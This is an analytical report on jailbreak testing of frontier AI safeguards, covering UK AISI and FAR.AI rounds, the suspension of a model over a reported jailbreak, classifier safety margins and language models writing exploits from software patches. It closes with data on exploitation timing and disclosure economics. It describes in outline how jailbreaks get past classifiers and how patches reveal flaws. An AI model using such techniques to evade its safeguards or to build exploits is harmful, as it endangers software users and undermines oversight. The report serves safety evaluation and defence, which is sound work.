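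The two results differ mainly because of the attackers. FAR.AI used a fixed set of attacks, while UK AISI's experts could adapt theirs. Unlike an ordinary attacker, UK AISI could also read the safety monitor's reasoning and OpenAI's exact policy wording, and see the classifiers' verdicts in real time. The "hours" in the system card therefore don't mean that safeguards had weakened since the seven-hour test, which was also about biology.

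These rounds are about as close as testing of a deployed product gets to an experiment on targeted fixes. UK AISI reported jailbreaks, OpenAI improved the system in response, and UK AISI attacked it again and found more. By the release, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks reported, but UK AISI still expected further testing to find similar ones.

That expectation is evidence that the fixes had not stopped a whole class of attacks, but each round of fixes may still have made the next jailbreak harder to find. The system card doesn't report how long each round took, and publishing those times would make this kind of testing much more informative.

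OpenAI's own search had a similar limitation. OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU-hours looking for universal jailbreaks and tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% without the jailbreak. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks, and after further fixes it succeeded on none, though that last result applies only to this one attack.

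Even a partial fix can matter more for long tasks than for single questions. OpenAI argues that serious cyberattacks need dozens or hundreds of exchanges with a model, and that the attacker's cost rises exponentially if each exchange needs a separate jailbreak. Suppose that a jailbreak works 90% of the time on each step of a 50-step task (an invented example). The chance of getting through all 50 steps without being blocked is

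0.9^50 ≈ 0.5%

If one block ends the whole attempt, the attacker needs about 194 attempts on average. But if the attacker can retry the blocked step, the task takes only about 56 tries in total, or 50 divided by 0.9. The exponential growth in attempts therefore depends on what happens after a block. Banning an account or cutting off access makes retrying much harder, while a refusal alone may barely slow the attacker.

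### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, one reported jailbreak led to the withdrawal of a commercial AI model for almost three weeks. Anthropic had released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
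|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The US government applies export controls, and Anthropic suspends both models for all users |
| 26 June | The government approves renewed access to Mythos 5 for some US organizations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the export controls on Fable 5 |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a new safety classifier |

The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers. They had found a way to prompt Fable 5 so that it identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone.

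Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described the finding as a narrow, potential jailbreak that essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The company said the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new frontier model releases.

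The company later published more evidence for this view. It reported that three less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. This is good evidence that the outputs in the report weren't very dangerous, but weaker evidence that the technique isn't, because it might produce more serious results on different software.

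The government's reasoning is harder to assess. Anthropic says the order cited national security authorities but gave no details of the specific concern, and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. It also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Because Anthropic was the company under restriction, its account shouldn't count as an independent statement of the government's view. The lifting of the controls also doesn't establish that officials had come to see the original jailbreak as minor.

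Outside critics disagreed about whether Fable 5's safeguards were too weak or too strict. *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, called it the "supposed safe version" of an earlier Anthropic model and noted how quickly its restriction had failed. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* said the model's filters were almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model, and gave the question "What is protein?" as an example.

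Both criticisms can be right, because a classifier can block many harmless questions and still miss a request that looks like ordinary programming work. That resemblance also helps explain why the fix for the Amazon technique led to more false alarms. Programmers ask models to find and fix flaws in code every day, so a classifier trained to stop the reported behaviour will block some of their requests too. A jailbreak that uses a strange format is easier to block without affecting other users.

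Anthropic reported that the new classifier blocked the specific technique in over 99% of cases, but gave no figure for variants. Its announcement therefore doesn't show whether the fix covers the same kind of request in different words or for different code. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in Fable 5 in tests two weeks later, but this doesn't settle the question either, because a variant of a narrow jailbreak wouldn't have counted as universal even if it had worked every time.

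It is also unclear how much the fix reduced the risk. When Fable 5's classifier blocks a request, the system sends it to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's tests showed that Opus 4.8 could find the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report, so a blocked user could presumably still get much the same answer. This supports Anthropic's claim that the jailbreak was minor, but it also suggests that the fix added false alarms but little protection against this use. The benefit would come from stopping the same technique on harder problems, where Fable 5 can do more than Opus 4.8.

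### The safety margin

Anthropic's claim that the jailbreak was minor depends partly on the safety margin, the probably harmless requests that its classifiers block as a precaution. The company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing this would frustrate some users.

A simplified model shows how the margin works. Suppose that a classifier gives each request a score s for how harmful it looks, and blocks every request with a score above a threshold t. Requests that are actually dangerous have scores of at least h, which is higher than t. The safety margin is then

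m = h − t

A jailbreak makes a request look less harmful and lowers its score by some amount d. The request gets through if

s − d ≤ t, which is the same as s ≤ t + d

The jailbreak can therefore unlock dangerous requests only if d is at least as large as m. For example, if the threshold is 60 and dangerous requests start at 80, a jailbreak that lowers scores by 15 unlocks requests up to 75, none of which are dangerous. One that lowers scores by 25 unlocks requests up to 85, including some dangerous ones.

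Unlike a targeted fix, the margin protects against any jailbreak that lowers the score by less than m, whatever technique it uses, including ones nobody has discovered yet. However, the margin also makes the system block every harmless request with a score between 60 and 80.

Real requests don't fit neatly on one scale. Anthropic also describes an ambiguous group between harmless and clearly harmful requests, such as looking for vulnerabilities, which could serve either attack or defence, and the classifiers are meant to block these too. People may reasonably disagree about where danger begins, and with a different h, a jailbreak rated minor could be rated serious. If a jailbreak disguises a request so well that the classifier can't read it, the score may fall too far for any practical margin to be enough.

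According to Anthropic, the Amazon technique unlocked only routine defensive work within the margin. If so, the safeguards worked as the company intended, even though the classifier failed to block the request. Fixing such a jailbreak can still make sense, because an attacker might combine it with another technique and get further. In FAR.AI's tests, expert-built combinations were far more successful than random ones.

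A wide margin may not last, because users complain about it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* reports changes that made the classifier block many fewer harmless biology requests than at launch. Raising the threshold can do this, but it shrinks the margin, so a weaker jailbreak can reach something dangerous. Making the scores more accurate can also do it, without giving up any protection. The number of harmless requests blocked falls either way, so publishing jailbreak results from before and after such a change would help show whether protection fell too.

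### Later releases

When a company releases a new model, it can keep its old filters, but the model may not have learned the same refusals as its predecessor. Without the outer safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely to 94.3% of severe biology requests, slightly less than GPT-5.5's 95.8%. It also answered 98.9% of harmless biology requests, up from 91.7%. OpenAI relied on the outer safeguards for further protection, and its new cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models.

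OpenAI says it has strengthened its cyber safeguards with each release since February 2026, focusing mainly on the whole system for GPT-5.6 and then more on the model's own training for GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, the company replays jailbreaks from earlier testing to check that old fixes still hold in the new model. These tests cover only known jailbreaks, and OpenAI's automated search still found new ones.

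## What a software patch gives away, and how fast exploits follow

Software companies have been fixing disclosed weaknesses for decades, and security firms have recorded when attackers exploited many of them. These records are relevant to the second half of the question, whether a fix helps attackers by revealing where a weakness is. With ordinary software it clearly can, because attackers can study the patch, but it is much harder to tell how many attacks start this way.

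An exploit is an input or program that uses a flaw in software, for example to crash it or take control of it. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before a patch exists. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski et al., 2026), Google's review of the zero-days of 2025, uses this definition, though some researchers use the term for any flaw the developer doesn't know about. An N-day is a flaw that is already public or patched but still present on systems that haven't updated, so a zero-day can later become an N-day. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming public and its installation. It is a bigger problem for software on millions of separate computers than for an AI model that runs on its developer's own servers.

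### Why a patch points to the flaw

Suppose a program asks for the user's age and misbehaves if the number is negative. The developer's patch adds one line that rejects negative numbers. Anyone who compares the old version with the new one will find that line, and can work out from it where the flaw is and what kind of input triggers it. This is called patch diffing. It doesn't require the source code, because there are tools for comparing the compiled programs that users install.

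Developers make patch diffing easier by changing as little as possible, according to Errata Security's blog post *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008). The post also explains how diffing spread. People who found flaws used to publish all the details, often with an exploit, and attackers used these before users could patch. When the industry largely stopped publishing details, security companies learned to get them from the patches instead.

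The post's example is the flaw behind Blaster, a worm that spread through Windows computers. The flaw's discoverers thought it was so serious that they refused to publish any details of how it worked. The post's author was then writing rules that helped a network security product recognize attacks, and needed those details to write one for this flaw. The author's team therefore compared the patched and unpatched versions of Windows, worked out the flaw and built an exploit to base the rules on. Withholding the details delayed these defenders but didn't keep the flaw secret from anyone with the right tools and skills.

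Errata Security reported that by 2008, criminal groups and many security companies were doing this regularly. It thought someone would probably have a working exploit within 24 hours of the patch for a major new flaw.

### An early attempt to automate it

The blog post was a response to Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues, in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*, who had shown that a computer could do part of this work. If P is the old program and P′ the patched one, their system looks for an input x for which

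P(x) is unsafe, but P′(x) is safe

The system compares the two versions, finds the checks that the patch added, and calculates an input that would fail one of them. If the new version rejects an input, the old version probably mishandled it. The system then tests the input on the old program, because some differences between versions have nothing to do with security.

The researchers tested this on five Microsoft programs and got an exploit for each, usually within a few minutes. The fastest took less than 30 seconds, including the comparison. They knew of no public exploit for three of the five flaws. However, none of the three versions of their method worked on all five programs. How much a patch gives away also depends partly on how the developer writes it, because the method only covers flaws fixed by adding a check. If the developer sets aside more memory instead, the patch contains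 no new check for the system to find.

Errata Security called the paper overstated, because Brumley and colleagues counted any input that broke a safety rule as an exploit, even if it only crashed the program. It said that building a fully working exploit from a patch takes five steps, and that the paper had automated only one, which was usually the quickest. This is a fair criticism of the title, but it understates the results. Brumley and colleagues report that they eventually took control of the program in three of the five cases, and that in a fourth they could read protected files. They also note that security practitioners were already studying patches by hand, and in some cases building exploits from them. Errata Security advised readers not to be more scared because of the paper, and said they should already have been very scared.

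Brumley and colleagues were mainly worried about how companies distribute patches. It took about 24 hours for 80% of the computers using Windows Update to check for a new patch, so an attacker who received it early could build an exploit and attack computers that hadn't had a chance to download it. They suggested three remedies. A company could disguise what the patch changes, but this might slow the program down, and Errata Security expected attackers' tools to catch up. It could speed up distribution by letting users' computers pass the patch to each other, though nobody knew if this would be fast enough. Or it could send out the patch encrypted, then release the short decryption key to everyone at once. This would give users a fairer chance but delay the fix, which is hard to justify when attackers are already using the flaw.

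### Language models that write exploits from patches

In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Anthropic researchers Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could turn a patch into a working exploit. They began with 18 security patches for the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages. Each model received the source code changes, the name of the affected component, a severity rating, and working copies of the old and patched versions, but had no internet access and no description of the flaw.

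The models first had to crash the old version but not the patched one, to show that they had found the right flaw. They then had to turn the crash into an exploit that ran code of the attacker's choosing. The researchers repeated the test on 21 patches for the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where the models had only compiled programs and Microsoft's short public notices to work from. A working exploit had to give an ordinary user full control of the computer.

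| Result | Firefox, 18 patches | Windows, 21 patches |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws crashed by Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 | 15 |
| Flaws crashed by Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 18 |
| Mythos Preview's first crash | About 12 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Working exploits, Opus 4.8 | 2 | 0 |
| Working exploits, Mythos Preview | 8 | 8 |

Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most capable model, produced its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. The eight Windows exploits cost about $15,700 in usage fees, or roughly $2,000 each. Progress between models was fast. Opus 4.5, an earlier model, could trigger a crash with only 2 of the 18 Firefox flaws. Mythos Preview was also much more consistent than Opus 4.8. In a separate test with 50 attempts per flaw, it triggered a crash every time with 7 of the Firefox flaws, while Opus 4.8 did so with only one.

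These times are short compared with the patch gap. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, puts a fix in its public source code before it releases the new version of the browser. For the patches in the study, the median wait was 19 days. The flaw that Mythos Preview exploited within an hour would have stayed open for another 18 days. Careful users can't do much about this part of the gap, because there is no finished update to install yet. Mozilla has since started releasing its small updates roughly weekly instead of monthly.

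With Windows, the patch and the update come out together, so the delay is in installing the update. Microsoft's automatic update service for organisations typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of enrolled devices, and forces a restart only on day 11. Xiao and colleagues estimate that Mythos Preview would have finished all eight exploits before the update reached any of those devices.

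The Firefox test was easier than attacking a real user because it ran the JavaScript engine outside the full browser. Attackers normally get in through a flaw in that engine and then need other flaws to get further. All the Windows flaws required the attacker to be running code on the computer already. The researchers also switched off the safeguards on Anthropic's public models, so an outsider would first need a jailbreak to use one of those models to write exploits. Even with a working exploit, an attacker has to find vulnerable targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, all of which take time and money.

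The times also come from the fastest of three attempts on each flaw, so an attacker would have to run many attempts in parallel to match them. The study didn't test human experts on the same patches. Even so, the main result is convincing, because each exploit had to work on the vulnerable version in an automated check. If Errata Security was right, experts could already build an exploit from a major patch within a day in 2008. Now one person without that expertise can do this for many patches at once, for a few thousand dollars. Xiao and colleagues recommend patching faster, but they consider eliminating whole classes of flaw a more durable solution.

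### Mandiant's time-to-exploit figures

Laboratory tests can't show how soon attackers exploit a flaw in practice. The best-known figures come from Mandiant, a Google-owned security company that investigates break-ins. Its time-to-exploit is the number of days from a patch's release to the first known exploitation of the flaw, and is negative if the exploitation came first.

Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the mean time to exploit as 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025. Mandiant's earlier reports cover the years in between.

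| Period | Flaws analysed | Mean time-to-exploit | Share exploited before the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 60 | 63 days | 58% |
| 2020 to early 2021 | – | 44 days | – |
| 2021–22 | 246 | 32 days | 62% |
| 2023 | 138 | 5 days | 70% |
| 2024 | – | −1 day | – |
| 2025 | – | −7 days (estimate) | – |

The 60 flaws in the top row come from *Think Fast* (Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan, 2020), Mandiant's report on that period. According to SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google's Mandiant*, the 63-day mean covers both 2018 and 2019. The 44-day figure is from SoS-VO's *Time-To-Exploit*, a summary of Mandiant's analysis of 2021–22, and the 2023 figures are from Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. The 62% figure is from Cybersecurity Dive.

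The definition seems to have stayed the same. Metrick and colleagues counted from the patch, as did the analysis of 2023. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, interprets the −7 days to mean exploitation before a patch is released. SoS-VO describes the measure slightly differently, as time from public disclosure, but in 2018–19 the patch came out on the day of disclosure for 59% of the flaws.

However, the later analyses selected flaws differently. Metrick and colleagues included any flaw that attackers exploited during the period, however old it was. Two of the flaws had identification numbers from 2010 and 2012, and the first known attacks on them came in 2019. The later analyses covered only flaws disclosed in 2021–22 or in 2023, so their means leave out the longest delays. For example, a figure published in October 2024 can't include the delay for a 2023 flaw that attackers first exploit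 in 2027.

In a set of 60 flaws, one that attackers first exploit nine years after the patch adds about 55 days to the mean. Part of the fall from 63 days to 5 may therefore come from how Mandiant selected the flaws, unless it had already removed the extreme cases from the older figure.

### What a negative mean measures

It is tempting to read −7 days as proof that attackers now exploit most flaws before the patch, or that they have become extremely fast at studying patches. It shows neither. Suppose that attackers exploit four flaws 30 days before the patch and six flaws 10 days after it (invented numbers). The mean is

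(4 × (−30) + 6 × 10) / 10 = −6 days

Yet attackers exploited six of the ten flaws only after the patch was out, and the median is 10 days.

More generally, if p is the share of zero-days,

mean = p × Z + (1 − p) × N

where Z is the mean for zero-days, which is negative, and N is the mean for flaws first exploited after the patch. Only N has anything to do with patch diffing, and even N includes attackers who learned about the flaw from a public notice or someone else's exploit.

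The mean can fall while N stays the same. For example, let Z be −30 days and N be 100 days (also invented numbers). If the share of zero-days rises from 62% to 70%, as it did in Mandiant's data between 2021–22 and 2023, the mean falls from about 19 days to 9, even though no attacker has become faster. The mean also falls if developers take longer to patch flaws that are already under attack, because the patch then comes longer after the first exploitation. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) presents the falling mean as a sign of accelerating zero-day exploitation and doesn't mention patch diffing as a cause.

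The mean time to exploit can fall even when there are fewer zero-days. Between 2023 and 2024 it fell from 5 days to −1, while the number of zero-days counted by Charrier and colleagues fell from 100 to 78. They counted 90 in 2025.

### Attacks that came after the patch

Leaving out zero-days gives a better measure of whether attackers have become faster at using patches. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* reports that, of the 41 flaws from 2023 first exploited after the patch, 29% were exploited within a week and 56% within a month. For 2018–19, Metrick and colleagues report that 12% of flaws were exploited within a week of the patch and another 15% by the end of the month. These seem to be shares of all 60 flaws. If so, about 28% of the 25 flaws first exploited after the patch were exploited within a week and 64% within a month.

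So there is no clear sign that early exploitation of patched flaws sped up between the two periods, even though the reported mean fell from 63 days to 5. Both samples are small and could hide a real change. Long delays became rarer. At least a quarter of the flaws in earlier years took more than six months to be exploited, but only two did in 2023. Some of that drop may again be because the later analysis left out older flaws.

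Xiao and colleagues cite the same 2020 report as evidence that exploits used to take much longer, and write that 16 of the 25 flaws took a month or more. They probably read the percentages as shares of the 25 flaws, but 15% of 25 isn't a whole number, while 15% of 60 is exactly 9. If the percentages refer to all 60 flaws, 16 is the number that attackers exploited within a month. The other examples of slow exploitation that Xiao and colleagues give are famous cases, such as the 2017 WannaCry attack, which came 59 days after the patch, but attackers were often faster than that.

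Exploits appear to have sped up since 2023. Charrier and colleagues describe a shrinking gap between the disclosure of a flaw and its widespread exploitation by several groups, especially those linked to China. Google Cloud reported that the time to mass exploitation fell from weeks to days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cloud Attackers Now Prefer Vulnerability Exploits Over Credentials, Google Cloud Finds*. In one December 2025 case, several groups were using a flaw to install cryptocurrency-mining software within 48 hours of its disclosure.

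Time-to-exploit records only the first attack, so it misses much of the exploitation that follows a patch. Help Net Security reports that at least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software as a zero-day in 2025, and three more began after the patch. The flaw still counts only as a zero-day in the statistics. Similarly, a North Korean group was using an older flaw in Adobe Flash months before its disclosure, and a Russian group was also using it eight days after.

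The patch may have helped the later groups, but they could also have learned from the disclosure or copied an existing exploit. Attackers can do much of the damage from a zero-day after it is disclosed. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) found that most of the flaws attackers used most often in 2023 had started as zero-days. But Schneier on Security's *Most of 2023’s Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days* (2024) also quotes the agencies as saying that attackers have the most success within two years after disclosure, and that a flaw becomes less useful over time.

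### A wider set of flaws

VulnCheck, another security company, keeps a list of flaws with evidence of exploitation, which covers far more products than Mandiant's analyses. VulnCheck counts the time to exploitation from the day a flaw's entry appears in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) found 884 flaws with their first evidence of exploitation in 2025. Its follow-up, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), adds 495 from the first half of 2026. The shares in the table are calculated from the counts in the full version of the follow-up, VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026).

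| First known exploitation | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 29.0% | 23.4% |
| 1–31 days after | 9.0% | 15.2% |
| 32–365 days after | 25.8% | 31.5% |
| More than a year after | 36.2% | 29.9% |

In both 2025 and the first half of 2026, attackers first exploited most of the flaws more than a month after publication. The median delay was 120 days in 2025 and 80 days in the first half of 2026. These figures don't contradict Mandiant's −7 days, because VulnCheck reports a median, counts from publication in the catalogue, and includes flaws that attackers first used many years later.

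The row for 1–31 days is the most relevant to patch diffing, since that is when a newly built exploit would work on the most unpatched systems. Its share rose from 9.0% to 15.2%, but the share of flaws exploited on or before the day of publication fell by almost as much, so the total within the first month hardly changed, going from 38.0% to 38.6%. The shift could be an early sign of faster exploitation, though some of it may only reflect small changes in when the catalogue entries appeared. Garrity said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* that the publication date is an imperfect marker of disclosure. This also means that a flaw exploited on the day of its publication isn't always a zero-day.

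Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report 2026* (2026) gives more alarming figures. The number of severe new flaws confirmed as exploited rose from 71 in 2024 to 146 in 2025. The median time from a flaw's publication to its addition to the US cybersecurity agency's list of exploited flaws fell from 8.5 days to 5.0. That median depends on how quickly the agency works as well as how quickly attackers do, so the fall could partly be due to faster reporting.

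All of these datasets contain only flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. The dates are also uncertain because, as CPO Magazine notes, companies often don't publish when an attack began, or give only the month or quarter. Any undetected attacks before the first known one would make the true delays shorter than the recorded ones.

### Flaws that attackers leave alone

Attackers never exploit most software flaws, as far as anyone knows. The number of newly exploited flaws on VulnCheck's list in the first half of 2026 was 1.4% of the number of flaws published in that period, down from a peak of 2.7% in the second half of 2023. An average time to exploitation covers only the flaws that were exploited, so a computer's owner can't use it to predict how soon someone will exploit the next one.

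Help Net Security reports that Mandiant found no known attacks on 72% of the 2023 flaws that had public exploit code, and no consistent link between when the code came out and when attacks began. Metrick and colleagues, though, list nine flaws from 2018–19 where attacks seem to have started within two days of the code's publication. They chose these cases for their speed, so the list shows that published code can lead to attacks very quickly, but not how often it does.

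How soon attackers use a flaw seems to depend more on how hard it is to exploit than on how much attention it gets or whether exploit code is public. Mandiant compared two flaws from 2023. A flaw in a payment plugin for online shops was easy to exploit, and automated attacks began soon after exploit code came out. A flaw in a Fortinet security product also had public exploit code and got immediate attention, but attackers took much longer to use it because they had to get past several layers of protection.

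If many flaws have gone unexploited because exploiting them is hard, AI models could change which flaws attackers target. Microsoft had rated exploitation as unlikely or less likely for 14 of the 21 Windows flaws in Anthropic's study. Mythos Preview produced crashes for 13 of them, and a full exploit for one that Microsoft had put in its lowest category. Garrity found no surge in exploitation by the end of June 2026. About 200 flaws had evidence of exploitation within 31 days of publication, much as in 2024 and 2025, even though the number of flaws published had risen by 45% in six months. But in a study published that June, Xiao and colleagues still described wide access to models like Mythos Preview as being in the future, so Garrity's figures mostly cover a period before many attackers could have used one.

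## Whether finding, fixing and publishing flaws has made software safer

A published patch protects everyone who installs it, but it also helps attackers find the flaw, which remains on every computer that hasn't updated. Whether publishing a patch is worthwhile depends largely on how many flaws the software has left and whether attackers would have found this one anyway. Researchers have argued about both questions for more than twenty years.

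### An argument for leaving flaws alone

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, a 2004 workshop paper published in a journal in 2005, Rescorla argued that there was no good evidence that the usual practice of finding, fixing and publishing flaws helps. If a well-meaning researcher finds a flaw that nobody else knows about and reports it, the developer publishes a fix, and attackers start using the flaw against computers without the fix. The damage from these public attacks is Cpub. If the researcher keeps quiet, nothing happens unless an attacker finds the same flaw. That attacker can then use it secretly, causing additional damage Cpriv, until someone notices and the developer publishes a fix. The public attacks then follow as before.

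If p is the probability that an attacker rediscovers the flaw, reporting it lowers the expected cost only if

p × (Cpriv + Cpub) > Cpub

If the secret attacks do as much damage as the public ones, p has to be above 50%. If they do a quarter as much, p has to be above 80%.

Rescorla had no direct measurements of p, so he estimated it from the supply of flaws. If people find flaws in random order, as he assumed, the chance that someone else will find a particular flaw is at most the share of the program's flaws that are ever found. That share is tiny in a program with a huge number of flaws, and fixing one hardly changes what is left for attackers. If a program has few flaws, each fix removes a noticeable share of them, so people should find new ones more and more slowly as the program ages.

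He looked for this slowdown in a public database of vulnerabilities. He found no significant downward trend in the number of flaws reported per quarter for four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1. When he grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. The data were therefore compatible with no depletion, in which case p would be close to zero and every disclosure would do net harm.

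Rescorla also worked through a case that was kinder to disclosure. He pooled all the data, although he knew that this exaggerated the decline, and fitted an exponential curve with an average time to discovery of 48.6 months. That corresponds to a half-life of about 2.8 years (the paper gives 2.5 in one place and three and a half in another). On this curve someone eventually finds every flaw, so p is 1 and disclosure seems to win. But keeping quiet postpones the harm, and economists usually count future harm as somewhat less bad than harm today. If d is the yearly discount rate and T the average time to rediscovery in years, Rescorla's condition simplifies to

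Cpriv / Cpub > −T × ln(1 − d)

With his value of T, secret attacks would have to do at least 12% as much damage as public ones at a discount rate of 3%, and at least 52% as much at a rate of 12%. He doubted that they did, because heavy use of a secret flaw tends to get noticed. He cited a claim that news of a secret flaw leaks after about a month on average, but computers often stayed unpatched for months after a disclosure.

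Rescorla limited his argument to the routine publication of new examples of known kinds of flaw, and thought that research into new kinds might well be worthwhile. He also said the argument would change if a developer could fix a flaw without revealing it, for example by including the fix in a regular update. He wasn't sure this was possible, because of persistent rumours that attackers studied patches. The evidence on patch diffing in the previous section shows that attackers can find flaws this way.

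The assumption that flaws are found in random order is the easiest to attack. In a mailing-list discussion of the paper, Thor Lancelot Simon objected that, in his experience, the bugs he found were very much the ones other people were likely to find. Rescorla replied that independent rediscovery was an open question that needed more study. The paper itself allows that people may keep rediscovering a few obvious flaws while hardly ever finding the many others.

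### Looking for depletion in OpenBSD

*Milk or Wine*, a 2006 study by Ozment and Schechter, tested the supply argument on better data. They chose OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long made security a priority, because its public records include every change to the source code. Ozment and Schechter searched old versions of the code by hand to find when each flaw first appeared, whereas Rescorla had to infer a flaw's age from the versions listed in a database.

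The study covered fifteen releases from May 1998 to November 2005 and counted 140 vulnerabilities, 87 of which were already present in the first release. People reported 58 of these old flaws in the first half of the period but only 28 in the second (the split leaves one out). The 95% confidence intervals, 43 to 73 and 18 to 38, don't overlap. According to a statistical model, people had found an estimated 67.6% of the old flaws by the end of the period, and the average wait for the next report had grown from about 20 days to about 42.

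So the supply of old flaws in OpenBSD does seem to have been running down, which contradicts Rescorla's no-depletion case. But it ran down slowly, since finding half of the old flaws took at least 2.6 years. That is close to the half-life in Rescorla's more optimistic case, where he still found no net benefit, so a reader can accept both the OpenBSD result and his conclusion.

Reports may also have declined because researchers lost interest in old code. Ozment and Schechter couldn't measure how hard people were looking. Only one of the seven models they tried fitted the data acceptably. They also sometimes had to count several flaws in bundled third-party software as one, which may have made the decline look steeper. However, they may have understated the improvement in security, because they didn't count changes that made the remaining flaws less serious, such as random placement of data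 in memory.

It is less clear why Rescorla found no decline in other systems. Ozment and Schechter criticise his database because it often omitted old versions, which makes flaws look younger than they are. But Rescorla had argued that this error would make depletion look faster, so it doesn't easily explain why he found none. His data may have been too noisy, or OpenBSD may be unusual. A later study by Shi, Zou and colleagues, *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, suggests that OpenBSD isn't unique. They extended the OpenBSD data to 2020, added nine years of data on the Firefox browser, and found that both became less vulnerable with time, although today's developers don't necessarily write safer code than their predecessors.

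New code adds new flaws. In OpenBSD, 61% of the code in the last release hadn't changed since the first, and 62% of the vulnerabilities dated from the first release, so the old code's share of the vulnerabilities was about proportional to its size. A program that changes faster than OpenBSD might gain new flaws as quickly as its developers fix old ones, even if each release keeps getting safer.

### How often two people find the same flaw

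Two studies from 2017 measured rediscovery more directly. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) searched 2,679 records of serious vulnerabilities for duplicate reports of the same flaw by different people or organisations. The records covered the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system, and OpenSSL, an encryption library used by many websites. Overall, 12.7% of the flaws had at least one duplicate report. OpenSSL had the lowest rate, 3.5%, but that comes from only two duplicates among 57 flaws, and its records omit the second discovery of its most famous flaw, Heartbleed.

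*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the US research organisation RAND, instead used data on 207 exploits from a private collection, dating from 2002 to 2016. The data came from a group of exploit developers that the study calls BUSBY. Ablon and Bogart checked how many of the underlying flaws had since become public through someone else's work. This happened to 5.76% of the stockpile in a typical year, 0.87% in a typical 90-day period, and about 40% over the full 14 years.

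The last column of the table shows how many times more damaging the secret attacks would have to be than the public ones for disclosure to be worthwhile, calculated from these rates using Rescorla's first inequality.

| Estimate | Share rediscovered | Cpriv needed, as a multiple of Cpub |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, 90 days | 0.87% | 114 |
| RAND, one year | 5.76% | 16.4 |
| Herr and colleagues, Chrome | 10.8% | 8.3 |
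| Herr and colleagues, Firefox | 14.0% | 6.1 |
| Herr and colleagues, Android | 21.9% | 3.6 |
| RAND, 14 years | About 40% | 1.5 |

If secret and public attacks were equally damaging, disclosure would be justified only if the rediscovery rate reached 50%. All of these rates are lower, and only RAND's 14-year figure comes close. But most of them cover a year or less, and a flaw may still be rediscovered after that. The multiples in the upper rows are therefore too high for a flaw that stays in use for a long time.

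The two studies disagree partly because they counted different things. BUSBY chose flaws that were useful for attacks, and its researchers may have used different methods from people who report bugs for a reward. Herr and colleagues counted all serious flaws, including some that may be hard to exploit. Popular software with a reward programme also attracts many people looking in the same places. Herr and colleagues also counted a match between an outside researcher and ClusterFuzz, Google's automated testing system, arguing that attackers can use similar tools.

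Both methods also miss cases. Herr and colleagues could count a duplicate only if it arrived between the first report and the patch, because few people report a flaw that is already public. Ablon and Bogart could count a rediscovery only if the flaw became public, so their data would leave out two attackers who secretly knew of the same flaw. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* also says that the RAND dataset is small and may not be typical.

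The gap is also smaller than it appears from the headline figures. Ablon and Bogart estimate that an exploit's flaw stays secret for 6.9 years on average, using a model in which the risk of discovery is constant. Under that model, about 13.5% of flaws would become public within a year, which is more than twice the usually quoted 5.76% and slightly above Herr and colleagues' overall rate. The two RAND figures probably differ because 5.76% is the median of the yearly rates, and because the 6.9-year estimate leaves out exploits whose status was uncertain and those that stopped working when the code changed.

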